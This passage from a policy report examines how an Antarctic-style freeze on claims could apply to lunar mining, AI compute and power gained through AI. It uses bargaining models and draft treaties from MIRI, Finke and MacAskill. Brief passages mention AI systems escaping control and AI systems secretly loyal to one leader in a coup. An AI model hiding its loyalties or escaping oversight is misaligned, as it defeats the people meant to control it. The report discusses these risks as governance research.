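The clause therefore needs a fourth paragraph that limits what parties and their companies may take while the agreement lasts. A total ban, as in Antarctica, would be simplest, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept one because both plan bases near the lunar south pole that may come to depend on local ice for water. The alternative is to cap each party at a fixed number of tonnes a year.

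A cap works because it prevents compound growth. If the American company could use only 100 tonnes of lunar material a year, it could build at most one 100-tonne copy a year and would have 16 plants in 2050 instead of 32,768. If the cap then lapsed and both fleets began doubling every year, the Chinese company would be four years behind instead of fifteen.

Parties could shrink the gap further by allowing extraction only for research and for keeping crews alive, and by banning the use of local material to build more mining equipment. Limits on the purpose of extraction are harder to check than limits on the quantity, as the dispute over Russia's seismic surveys shows, so the agreement would probably need both.

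Two gaps would remain:

- **Sunlight.** Nobody has to dig for it, and a company could build huge solar farms in orbit from material launched from Earth. The limit would have to cover energy as well, with an exemption for ordinary satellites and crewed bases.
- **Idle equipment.** The company could ship plants from Earth and leave them parked until 2050. Launch costs would restrain this, but a known end date would make it more tempting.

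The second gap is a problem for MacAskill's expiry dates, because parties can prepare for the day the rules lapse. One answer is to review the agreement on a fixed date but keep the cap in force until a replacement takes effect, as the Antarctic parties did with their mining ban. Any party that likes the cap can then block the replacement, so a temporary rule may become permanent. That still looks like the smaller risk, because states can lift a cap that has lasted too long but could hardly recall thousands of machines.

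The same reasoning applies to the high seas. No state may claim them, but every state is free to build installations there. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the solar panels would cover about 7.2 million square kilometres of ocean, nearly the area of Australia. Whoever built them would own only the panels, but everyone else would have to sail around them. The deep seabed has firmer rules. The 1982 law of the sea convention treats its minerals as the common heritage of mankind and requires miners to share the revenue, but the United States never joined.

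### Who would stop a launch?

The most obvious objection is that nobody would enforce the agreement. Barentine and Venkatesan point out that the Outer Space Treaty has no real means of enforcement and no definitive way to resolve disputes. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) argues from historical precedent on Earth that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed.

In the invented example where Antarctic mining pays very well, the stay-or-leave condition used a prize of 200 and a combined cost of leaving of 45. If Forethought is even roughly right, the prize in space would be vastly larger. If it were 10,000 and the cost of leaving were still 45, a state would stay only if it thought breakout had less than a 0.45 per cent chance of success. Embarrassment and trade sanctions cannot raise the cost of leaving enough to offset such a large prize, so the other parties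 would have to be able to stop a breakout, which the Antarctic parties have never had to do.

States would have some means of enforcing the cap, at least early on. Few of them can launch heavy equipment, and anyone with suitable radar can track the launches. The Outer Space Treaty already requires each government to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, so a government could enforce the cap by refusing launch licences. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that other countries would be more likely to intervene in time if a resource grab clearly broke international law. A cap would provide that clarity, which current law lacks.

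This answer is fairly good for the Moon and weaker for distant asteroids, which nobody watches closely. It is weakest if the most powerful state leaves. The United States made more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, and probably no one would refuse it a licence.

### Rewarding whoever launched first

Another complaint is that a freeze would protect the countries already in space. Article IV had this effect in Antarctica, because it preserved only the claims and grounds for claims that states had established before the treaty took effect in June 1961. Slow negotiations would make the problem worse in space, because companies would rush to land equipment before the rules took effect. The parties could reduce this risk by dating the freeze from the day talks began. The Antarctic negotiators did not do this, so new bases could still support claims for more than eighteen months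 after the treaty was signed.

The cap would also restrict the leader most, since a country without rockets gives up nothing by promising not to mine the Moon. If RAND's first view is right and technology spreads, twenty years of waiting would let other countries catch up. If its second view is right, the freeze would help nobody, and the leader would be even further ahead when the agreement ended.

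The main difficulty is therefore getting the leader to consent. A government that is sure of winning has as little reason to sign as Perón had in 1950, but one that is merely ahead might sign. MacAskill argues, about AI development in general, that a certain 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole. This reasoning only works while the leader still doubts it will win, so the best time to negotiate is probably before anyone has landed a working plant.

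Common Wealth has a different aim, which is for the wealth of space to benefit everyone. A freeze would keep that possible but would not distribute any wealth, and a final settlement among a few space powers could still leave most countries out.

### What waiting would cost

Supporters of space mining argue that it could supply scarce metals and move polluting industry to places with no air or life to harm. They also argue that investors will pay the enormous cost only if they can own what they find. Common Wealth reports these arguments to attack them, but the point about investment is serious, because no company would spend billions on a plant it could not run until 2050.

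The delay would matter more the faster the economy grows. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, energy use on Earth could rise a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, before industry had to expand beyond Earth. If energy use doubled every two and a half years, that room would last about 17 years, so a 20-year freeze would hold back little growth. If it doubled every year, the room would last less than seven years, and the freeze would hold back a great deal of growth over the remaining thirteen. At today's rates of growth, the room would last for centuries. This is an argument for tying the length of the freeze to the size of the economy or, as MacAskill suggests, to the amount of computation done, rather than to a fixed number of years.

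States could also allow some mining without deciding who owns the Moon. Common Wealth describes a 2022 proposal by Rebecca Lowe, written for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, to have an international committee rent out plots of lunar land for limited periods. A tenant would have the exclusive use that investors want, and the rent could go into a common fund until a final settlement. The Timor Sea arrangement worked in a similar way, but involved only two governments and one kind of resource. The Antarctic minerals convention, which had to satisfy twenty governments, never issued a licence.

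## Suspending claims to compute

Companies already own millions of AI chips and run them around the clock. Countries had competing claims to the Antarctic Peninsula that a treaty could suspend, but no government disputes that Google owns the chips in its data centres. Governments disagree instead over how much compute each country should have, whether its companies may buy or rent more, and whether it may build chip factories. The United States, for example, restricts which AI chips Nvidia, the largest designer of them, may sell to China. These restrictions don't take property from Chinese companies, but they may cause those companies to fall behind.

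No state seems to have formally claimed a fixed share of the world's compute, so a freeze modelled on Article IV would have no such claims to preserve. Its drafters would first have to define the entitlement to be preserved until a final settlement. The simplest would be a right to some share of the total, with its size left to that settlement.

### Who owns compute and who uses it

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling.

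Most of the companies that build the most capable models own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
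| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The middle column adds up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million chips are a quarter of the world's compute, the total is about 20 million, and these five developers used roughly 30 per cent of it. Companies use much of the rest to serve cloud customers and to select the posts and advertisements people see.

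Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China 15 per cent. China's share by location is three times its share by ownership, but the two estimates cover different sets of chips and different dates, so the gap does not show that China's share collapsed.

An agreement on shares would have to choose one of these measures. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips that an American company owns in Malaysia. The chips count toward the American share by ownership, the Malaysian share by location and the Chinese share by use. Presumably Washington would prefer to count by use, since Chinese companies would then have to declare what they rent abroad, and Beijing would prefer to count by ownership.

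The ability to make chips is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

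### Why denying legal effect is not enough

Like the self-copying plant on the Moon, compute helps its user get more compute. Running finished models for customers (inference) brings in money for chips. Using chips for research produces better models, which attract more customers and investors. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025.

The compute OpenAI uses rose about 17-fold in two years, doubling every six months. The industry as a whole grows more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, although that measures the computing power added, not the total stock.

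Small differences in these rates soon matter. In the following original example, two parties each start with one unit of compute. Party A doubles its holdings every six months and Party B every twelve.

| After | Party A | Party B | A's multiple of B | B's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 years | 64 | 8 | 8 | 11% |

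Party B has grown eightfold but has still lost most of its relative position. The multiple doubles every year, so it would be 32 after five years.

If the agreement also included a clause copied from Article IV, no chip that a party installed while the agreement was in force could support or weaken its claim to a share. After three years, Party B could still argue that it deserves half, and Party A would not be allowed to reply that it has eight times as many chips. But the parties would have to negotiate the final settlement, and each would compare any offer with what it would have if the talks failed.

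A simple bargaining model gives each side its no-deal position plus half the gain from agreeing. Suppose a deal would save the parties 8 units between them, perhaps by ending a wasteful race. Party A, which would have 64 units without a deal, ends with 68. Party B, which would have 8, ends with 12, or 15 per cent of the total. If they had made an even deal at the start, each would have had half. The clause changes neither result, because Party A does not need a legal argument to keep using its chips.

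The multiple would be smaller if fast growth slowed on its own, for example because customers stopped paying for more inference. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so Party A must keep buying to stay ahead. Neither point would make the clause work while the gap is widening, so a freeze on claims to compute would also need a standstill.

### The first drafts limited training

Nearly all the published proposals are standstills intended for safety. They would limit how much computation anybody may use to train an AI system, usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide ceiling on training compute. Another 2023 proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, would have had developers pause when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. A per-model limit is the same for everybody,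 so proposals like these did not have to divide compute among claimants.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles, with these limits on training:

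| Size of training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the upper one in under three hours. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the upper threshold, so the draft would ban training runs of a size that companies have already done.

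Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Research into better training methods or better AI chips would also need permission or be illegal. An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

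### Would MIRI's draft fix the ranking?

None of the fifteen articles divides compute between countries or reserves any country's claim to a larger share. That is reasonable in a treaty meant to prevent extinction, but the draft would still affect how much compute each country ends up with.

The agreement sets the same training limits for everyone, so an American company with a hundred times the chips of a Chinese rival could not train a larger model. This resembles the Antarctic mining ban, which works without an agreed owner because it applies equally to every party. But models that exist when the agreement starts stay in use, and their owners may modify them only slightly, so whoever has the best model then would probably keep that advantage.

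The draft leaves the present distribution of chips alone. The council may limit annual production to replacements and "modest expansion", and if every owner only replaces what wears out, their shares stay the same. China could raise its share by buying chips, since the draft presumes approval for sales between parties, though it does not oblige the United States to drop its export controls. But transfers of chipmaking machines need the council's consensus, so the United States could block every transfer to China. Combined with the limits on chip research, this veto would preserve the American side's lead in production more firmly than its lead in chips.

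The agreement fixes political power most firmly, because the council can amend it by consensus while other parties may only send recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and is the quickest way to change the rules as technology changes. But a country that joins the Antarctic Treaty late can at least apply for a vote by doing research there, whereas France, Britain or India could join the council only if the United States and China both agreed.

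The withdrawal clause removes the physical head start that a state would otherwise keep when a treaty ends, a problem Article IV does not address. A party that leaves must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, hand over or destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The clause is also a strange one for a state that wants its position preserved, because signing would put at risk chips it already owned, and the United States would have far more to lose than China.

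The draft is vague about when the restrictions would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once research has made superintelligence safe, and add that leaders may also want progress on the concentration of power. Whether a country with 5 per cent of the chips could then ask for more would depend on the politics at the time.

### A five-year term and a later decision

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when such limits should be relaxed. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed on a ceiling for training and raise it in steps. He recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the ceiling, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not accept the draft after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

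This defers a decision, as Article IV does, but the decision is about safety. Several of Finke's candidate conditions, such as an expert consensus or a period without serious incidents, concern whether it is safe to continue. Countries could agree that it is safe and still not have settled who should get the additional compute.

The parties' compute could also diverge while the agreement is in force, because a ceiling on training does not by itself limit how many chips a party may own. If Party A kept doubling its compute every six months and Party B every twelve, A would hold 32 times as much as B after five years and 128 times as much after seven. Real growth would probably be slower, since nobody could use the extra chips to train larger models. But revenue from inference would still pay for many of them, and a company that expected the agreement to lapse would have a reason to stockpile.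 Finke warns that developers might use the time before expiry to prepare.

One of his provisions would protect the existing order quite directly, by letting any signatory withdraw on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to train a model at the limit. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so signatories would have "enough time to stay ahead of the non-signatory". The Antarctic Treaty protects states that refuse to recognise a claim, but a country outside this agreement would have no similar protection.

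A joint project would come closest to leaving shares of compute undecided. Finke, following Scher and colleagues, considers making a single worldwide AI development project a condition for relaxing the limits. The project would be the compute equivalent of the condominium that the State Department proposed for Antarctica in 1948, and its members would decide together what to build. Finke thinks it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation. If the condition required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limits in place by refusing.

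### Dividing a cap

To stop the gap from widening, the parties would have to cap the chips themselves. They could not set the cap at zero, because hundreds of millions of people already use services that run on these chips. Any cap above zero would also be a rule about how the parties divide the chips.

The next example is also an original illustration. One side holds 70 units and the other 5, roughly like the five American companies and all Chinese companies. The table shows what four simple rules would do in three years.

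| Rule | Larger holder | Smaller holder | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both may only replace old chips | 70 | 5 | 14 to 1 |
| Both may grow by 10% a year | 93 | 7 | 14 to 1 |
| Both may add 5 units a year | 85 | 20 | 4 to 1 |
| The total stays at 75, a fifth of all chips wear out each year, and the two split the replacements equally | 54 | 21 | 2.6 to 1 |

The first two rules look neutral and preserve the existing ranking, while the last two look generous to the smaller holder, though they give each side the same allowance. Choosing any of these rules means taking a position on what each side deserves.

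Governments have agreed to an explicit ranking before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage in battleships and Japan three-fifths as much. Many Japanese officers resented this ratio, which was fixed for as long as the treaty lasted.

A without-prejudice clause would help here. The parties could accept one of the first two rules and declare that the interim split has no bearing on the final one. As with space resources, they could also date their baselines from the day talks began. The parties would still be unequal, but they would negotiate the final settlement at a ratio of 14 to 1, instead of the 112 to 1 they would reach after three more years of growth at the rates in the earlier example.

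Chips are easier to redistribute later than land or lunar plants because they wear out. Under the table's fourth rule, the holders would stand at 48 and 27 after five years, without anyone confiscating a working chip. If the parties kept the replacement rule open to review, most of the question would remain unsettled.

### Inspecting a data centre

Any Consultative Party can send observers to an Antarctic station at any time, and what they look for is mostly visible. Inspecting data centres would be harder, and inspectors would first have to find them. Large ones can be detected by their power lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100, although their draft covers sites with more than 16.

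Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing, since the same rack can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The draft proposes cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning samples of the declared work to check that the results match. Operators could also connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster links than answering questions does. Aarne and colleagues, whose estimates the draft relies on, estimate that chips able to resist a state's tampering and report reliably on themselves are two to five years away. Until then, foreign inspectors would have to be on site continuously, or the operators would have to switch the chips off. Companies and armies would accept either less readily than Antarctic scientists accept a visit every decade or two.

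The draft's provisions for surprise visits are weaker than the Antarctic Treaty's. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so as long as China and the United States are its only two members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and nobody may inspect it more than twenty times a year without the council's agreement. Scher and colleagues rely on other methods to compensate, including each side's own spies and satellites and a promise of asylum for whistleblowers.

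A cap on the number of chips would require much less intrusive inspections than a ban on certain uses. Inspectors could count racks without learning what ran on them, and they could check the count against factory records because so few companies make advanced chips.

The main difficulty is establishing the starting figure. Chinese companies' recorded share of just over 5 per cent is a little over 1 million H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought in another 100,000 to 1 million, which the recorded share leaves out. China's real holdings could therefore be between a tenth larger than recorded and nearly double. The smuggled chips would hardly change the American lead, but they would be awkward for a treaty that based quotas on existing stock, because China would have to admit to having them to get credit for them.

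### Why the leader would refuse

American companies have most of the compute, their share is rising, and China's main chipmaker may be falling further behind. If the US government thinks compute will decide who dominates the next few decades, each year without an agreement improves its position. A cap would stop that, and an open promise about shares would invite others to ask for part of what American companies had paid for. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their draft. Stopping alone would be worse for the US, since they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

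The strongest reply is that the prize may not be worth the risk of racing for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a confident leader has a 0.9 chance of securing a prize worth 1,000 and would lose a combined 45 by leaving. Under the stay-or-leave condition the leader leaves, because the expected prize of 900 is far more than 45. Now suppose that racing also carries a chance q of a catastrophe in which the leader would lose 10,000. Racing is then worth 900 − 10,000q, and the leader stays if q is above about 8.6 per cent. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a risk of human extinction of about 10 per cent, a figure many experts give. They would put the loss far higher than 10,000, so a much smaller risk would be enough to make the leader stay.

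This works only if the leader believes the risk is real and that an agreement would stop its rivals as well. Governments do not currently seem to believe both. Finke reports that, at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

Even a leader that accepted the argument would have no reason to leave each party's share of compute undecided. Fear of superintelligence is a reason to cap everyone's compute, and it might well make the leader want its rivals to have less. The most likely result is a freeze at the current ratio.

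A better argument for keeping shares open is that the American lead may be less secure than it looks. By Finke's figure, American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, despite a lead of about 14 to 1 in owned chips. Rented and smuggled chips partly explain the small gap, as does the spread of better methods. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country with a fourteenth of the chips could match today's leading model in about two and a half years. A government that knows its advantage could shrink that quickly might make concessions for a guaranteed place in the final settlement.

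China's bargaining position is also better than its share of the chips suggests, because no limit on dangerous AI would work without China. In the bargaining model, Party B could threaten to spoil the agreement as well as to walk away with its 8 units. It would have to use that threat before signing, because under MIRI's draft a party that wanted to reopen the terms later could leave only by giving up its large clusters.

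## Suspending claims to power gained through AI

Some of what advanced AI may bring its owners is harder for inspectors to count than chips. A state might gain a military advantage, such as the ability to find all its rivals' submarines at sea. A company or a small group of officials might gain control of government functions such as policing or pension payments. Whoever automates most work first might collect a large share of the resulting wealth. In each case, the first to make the gain would probably come to treat it as its own.

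None of these gains is a claim like Australia's to its sector of Antarctica. A country can have the strongest army without asserting a right to it, and a company can run the software that pays pensions without claiming the pension system. Wealth comes closest, because companies legally own their profits, but governments accept that ownership and disagree about who may tax the profits.

In Antarctica, a state could use a hut as evidence for its claim to territory, and legal title was supposed to give it control. AI could give a state or company control without legal title. A rule that only denied legal effect to what states and companies do would therefore not stop them from gaining control this way.

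### How control becomes a right

Such a rule could still matter, because control often becomes a right once other governments accept it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members to acquire them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. India tested one in 1974, too late to join as a nuclear-weapon state, and has never signed.

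A freeze could try to stop AI from producing a similar privilege. Governments could refuse to recognise a gain as a right, declare that the question of final authority stays open, and name a date after which gains do not count in the final settlement. This would work like a critical date in a territorial dispute. The cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected states that were already ahead, so a date meant to avoid this must come before the gains. But the treaty opened for signature in 1968, eighteen months after its cut-off, so no government could qualify by rushing a test.

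### A draft rule

The following text is an original illustration, not a published proposal. In it, a "gain" means military, political or economic power that a party, its companies or its officials acquire through advanced AI after 1 January 2027.

1. No party recognises any gain as a right, and no party gives up a right that it held before that date.
2. No gain can support a larger vote, a larger share of income or any authority over others in the final settlement, and the lack of a gain cannot count against anyone.
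3. While this agreement is in force, no party may use a gain to change a border, replace another state's government or alter this agreement. The other parties will refuse to recognise any such change.
4. A company that performs a public function does so on behalf of the public authority, which must remain able to take the function back.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 follow Article IV closely. Paragraph 3 replaces the ban on new claims, and paragraph 4 has no Antarctic counterpart.

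The definition of power gained through AI is the weakest part. By 2035 almost everything a large economy does may involve AI, and no tribunal could say how much of a country's growth came from it. The parties could avoid the problem by ignoring every change in power since 2027, whatever its cause. But then a country that had grown through ordinary schooling and investment would enter the settlement at its 2027 weight. This would be unfair to poorer countries, which have the most ordinary growth still to come.

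### A state that could win any war

Suppose that in 2031 one state's AI can locate every missile submarine and disable its rivals' command networks. The state attacks nobody, but its rivals can no longer count on being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. When talks on a final settlement open in 2035, paragraph 2 stops its delegates from arguing that it deserves three-quarters of the votes because it guarantees everyone's security. The other states may agree to that share anyway out of fear. Under general treaty law, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, but this state would not have to threaten anyone.

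If a state used power gained through AI to annex a neighbour's island, the others would withhold recognition under paragraph 3. Withholding recognition helped Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania after the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. The United States refused to recognise the annexation for 51 years and let Baltic diplomats go on working in Washington. This did not remove Soviet troops, but it let the three countries present their independence in 1991 as restored, and Western governments accepted this quickly.

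Non-recognition preserves a legal position until the balance of power changes. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Non-recognition would be useful if a lead in AI were equally short, but of little use if the lead lasted.

### A company that runs the pension office

Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2028 a government pays a company 4 billion a year to run its pensions and benefits with AI, and dismisses most of its own staff. By 2033 another supplier would do the work for the same price, but switching would cost 30 billion. The company can then ask for almost 6 billion more a year for a five-year renewal, because paying the increase would still cost the government less than switching.

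Paragraphs 1 and 2 would not help, since in most legal systems a company cannot acquire public authority just by exercising it for a long time. The government's problem is that it depends on the company. Paragraph 4 would require it to keep trained staff and its own copy of the data, and to test a second supplier every year. If that cost half a billion a year and cut the cost of switching suppliers to 5 billion, the company could ask for at most 1 billion extra.

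A company in this position might raise prices or, more seriously, refuse to carry out a law it disliked or take over the work of government altogether. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the English East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company kept striking coins in the emperor's name until 1835, long after it had become the real government there, and final authority remained formally unsettled the whole time.

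Paragraph 4 is therefore the most useful part of the draft, and any government could adopt it now, without a treaty, as a rule for its own contracts.

### Holding the winner to the rule

A decisive lead shifts every term in the stay-or-leave condition toward leaving. It raises p because nobody can stop the breakout, lowers k because sanctions hardly hurt an economy that can make everything itself, and lowers s because the leader needs little from the other parties.

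Other countries would have to act earlier, while they still had something to withhold. In the Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain. He expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because factories and their equipment are slow to build. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a rougher method, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter any bid for dominance by being able to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure. This would work only until the leader learned to protect its data centres.

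Some enforcement could come from inside the leading state, because a ruler who breaks an agreement today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. AI could remove that check. MacAskill cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on coups in which AI systems are loyal to one leader, hide their loyalties, or give a small group sole access to new weapons. The countermeasures he lists include requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

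If a country made the draft rule part of its domestic law, AI systems built in this way would also refuse orders that broke the rule. The Antarctic Treaty has no equivalent safeguard, since an icebreaker goes wherever its captain steers it, even if that breaks the treaty. But the safeguard depends on who trains the systems, and a leader powerful enough to ignore the rule might be able to retrain them or change the law.

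### Promising before anyone knows who will win

A simple calculation made for this report shows how confident of winning a race a state can be and still prefer an agreement. Suppose the winner of a race would get 95 units of wealth and the loser 5, while an agreement would split the same 100 units 60 to 40 in the winner's favour. Suppose also that a cautious state values wealth by its square root, so each extra unit matters less than the one before.

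For a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning, signing is worth 0.6 × √60 + 0.4 × √40, or about 7.2. Racing is worth 0.6 × √95 + 0.4 × √5, or about 6.7, so the state signs. The table shows the point at which a state stops signing.

| Winner's and loser's shares under the agreement | A cautious state signs if its chance of winning is below |
| --- | --- |
| 60 and 40 | 67% |
| 80 and 20 | 74% |
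| 90 and 10 | 78% |

A confident front-runner will sign only if the others let the winner keep most of the prize. A state that cares only about its average share refuses all three agreements once its chance of winning exceeds 50%.

Once the race is over, the winner compares √95 without the agreement to √60 under it and regrets having signed. So early promises are easier to obtain but no easier to enforce. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when it needed far more capital. A promise is more likely to hold if the party carries it out before the result is known, for example by giving other countries shares in its AI companies now. The winner could still confiscate the shares, but it would be taking other countries' property.

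MacAskill considers a much larger bargain of this type, in which China would let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone in return for credible American commitments to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He calls this "a hard ask", which understates the difficulty.

### A one-month pause and a convention

MacAskill has also sketched a way to get governments to negotiate in time. In a note for Forethought, which he describes as work in progress and does not plan to pursue, he proposes a convention to govern the intelligence explosion:

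1. Experts define a threshold that marks its beginning. Technical benchmarks, investment and economic indicators serve as guidelines, and a panel of leading experts decides when AI has crossed it.
2. The United States commits in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and to hold a convention.
3. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not try anything aggressive, such as stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system.
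4. The delegates draft treaties on matters with little or no regulation. MacAskill's examples include further AI development, new weapons, space resources, and the protection of democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers or police.

The threshold has to be late enough for politicians to take the matter seriously and for AI to help with the negotiations, but early enough for other countries to have leverage. MacAskill's examples of leverage include stealing model weights, refusing to supply essential equipment, and even nuclear retaliation.

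He raises seven objections to his own proposal. He concedes that a front-runner has little incentive to stop, but argues that a pause would make theft, supply cuts and pre-emptive attacks less likely, and that leaders who now hold the most power may fear what an explosion would do to them. Another objection is that the League of Nations and the UN proved fairly ineffective, but he answers that narrower treaties, such as the one banning chemical weapons, have done much better. Some will say that politicians who see the explosion coming will act without advocacy and the rest never will, but he thinks advocacy can change how many see it coming.

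Three more objections concern timing. The plan would come too late if the explosion took days or weeks, which he considers very unlikely. A month's pause could be too long if the leader were only a few months ahead, though he expects a lead of more than a month. If Finke's estimate of the American lead over China is right, the pause would use up about a seventh of that lead. Rivals would also get an extra month to steal model weights, but he expects them to gain more by attending.

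The objection that matters most for a freeze is that the treaties would have no force, because the United States would soon have all the power anyway. MacAskill replies that the United States might honour them regardless, and that the parties could build in guarantees, such as moving further AI development into an international collaboration. The first reply is only a hope. The second is better, but it would require a government to hand over the source of its advantage when that advantage was greatest.

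One month is very short for so many treaties, but the 1959 Antarctic conference took less than seven weeks, after long preparatory talks. MacAskill similarly notes that delegates draft most constitutions before the formal convention opens. Without such preparation, the month would produce very little.

Waiting for a threshold also has risks. A commenter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that by the time anyone had verified a trigger, a dangerous system might already have escaped. Hatz reports that Toby Ord drew a related lesson from the Manhattan Project, where spies kept the Soviet Union close behind. Ord concluded that a leading team would have very little time for safety work if it left that work until just before the breakthrough. MacAskill says the best alternative to waiting is to regulate now, but thinks governments would then lack the better information and help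 from AI that they could have later.

The pause is a standstill and would not freeze anyone's position. But governments could adopt something like the draft rule before the convention and set its date well before the threshold. Delegates would then know from the start that a last-minute sprint would gain them nothing in the text, though it might still bring large advantages elsewhere.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

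In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts side by side. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue". Both give its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions claims to power gained through AI.

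US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the US-China AI talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, which gave 27 November as the date of the next round. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

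The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control.

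This understanding might slow down a rash attack, but it would leave a military lead intact. Bessent insisted in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. The two presidents' next chance to agree on anything firmer is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

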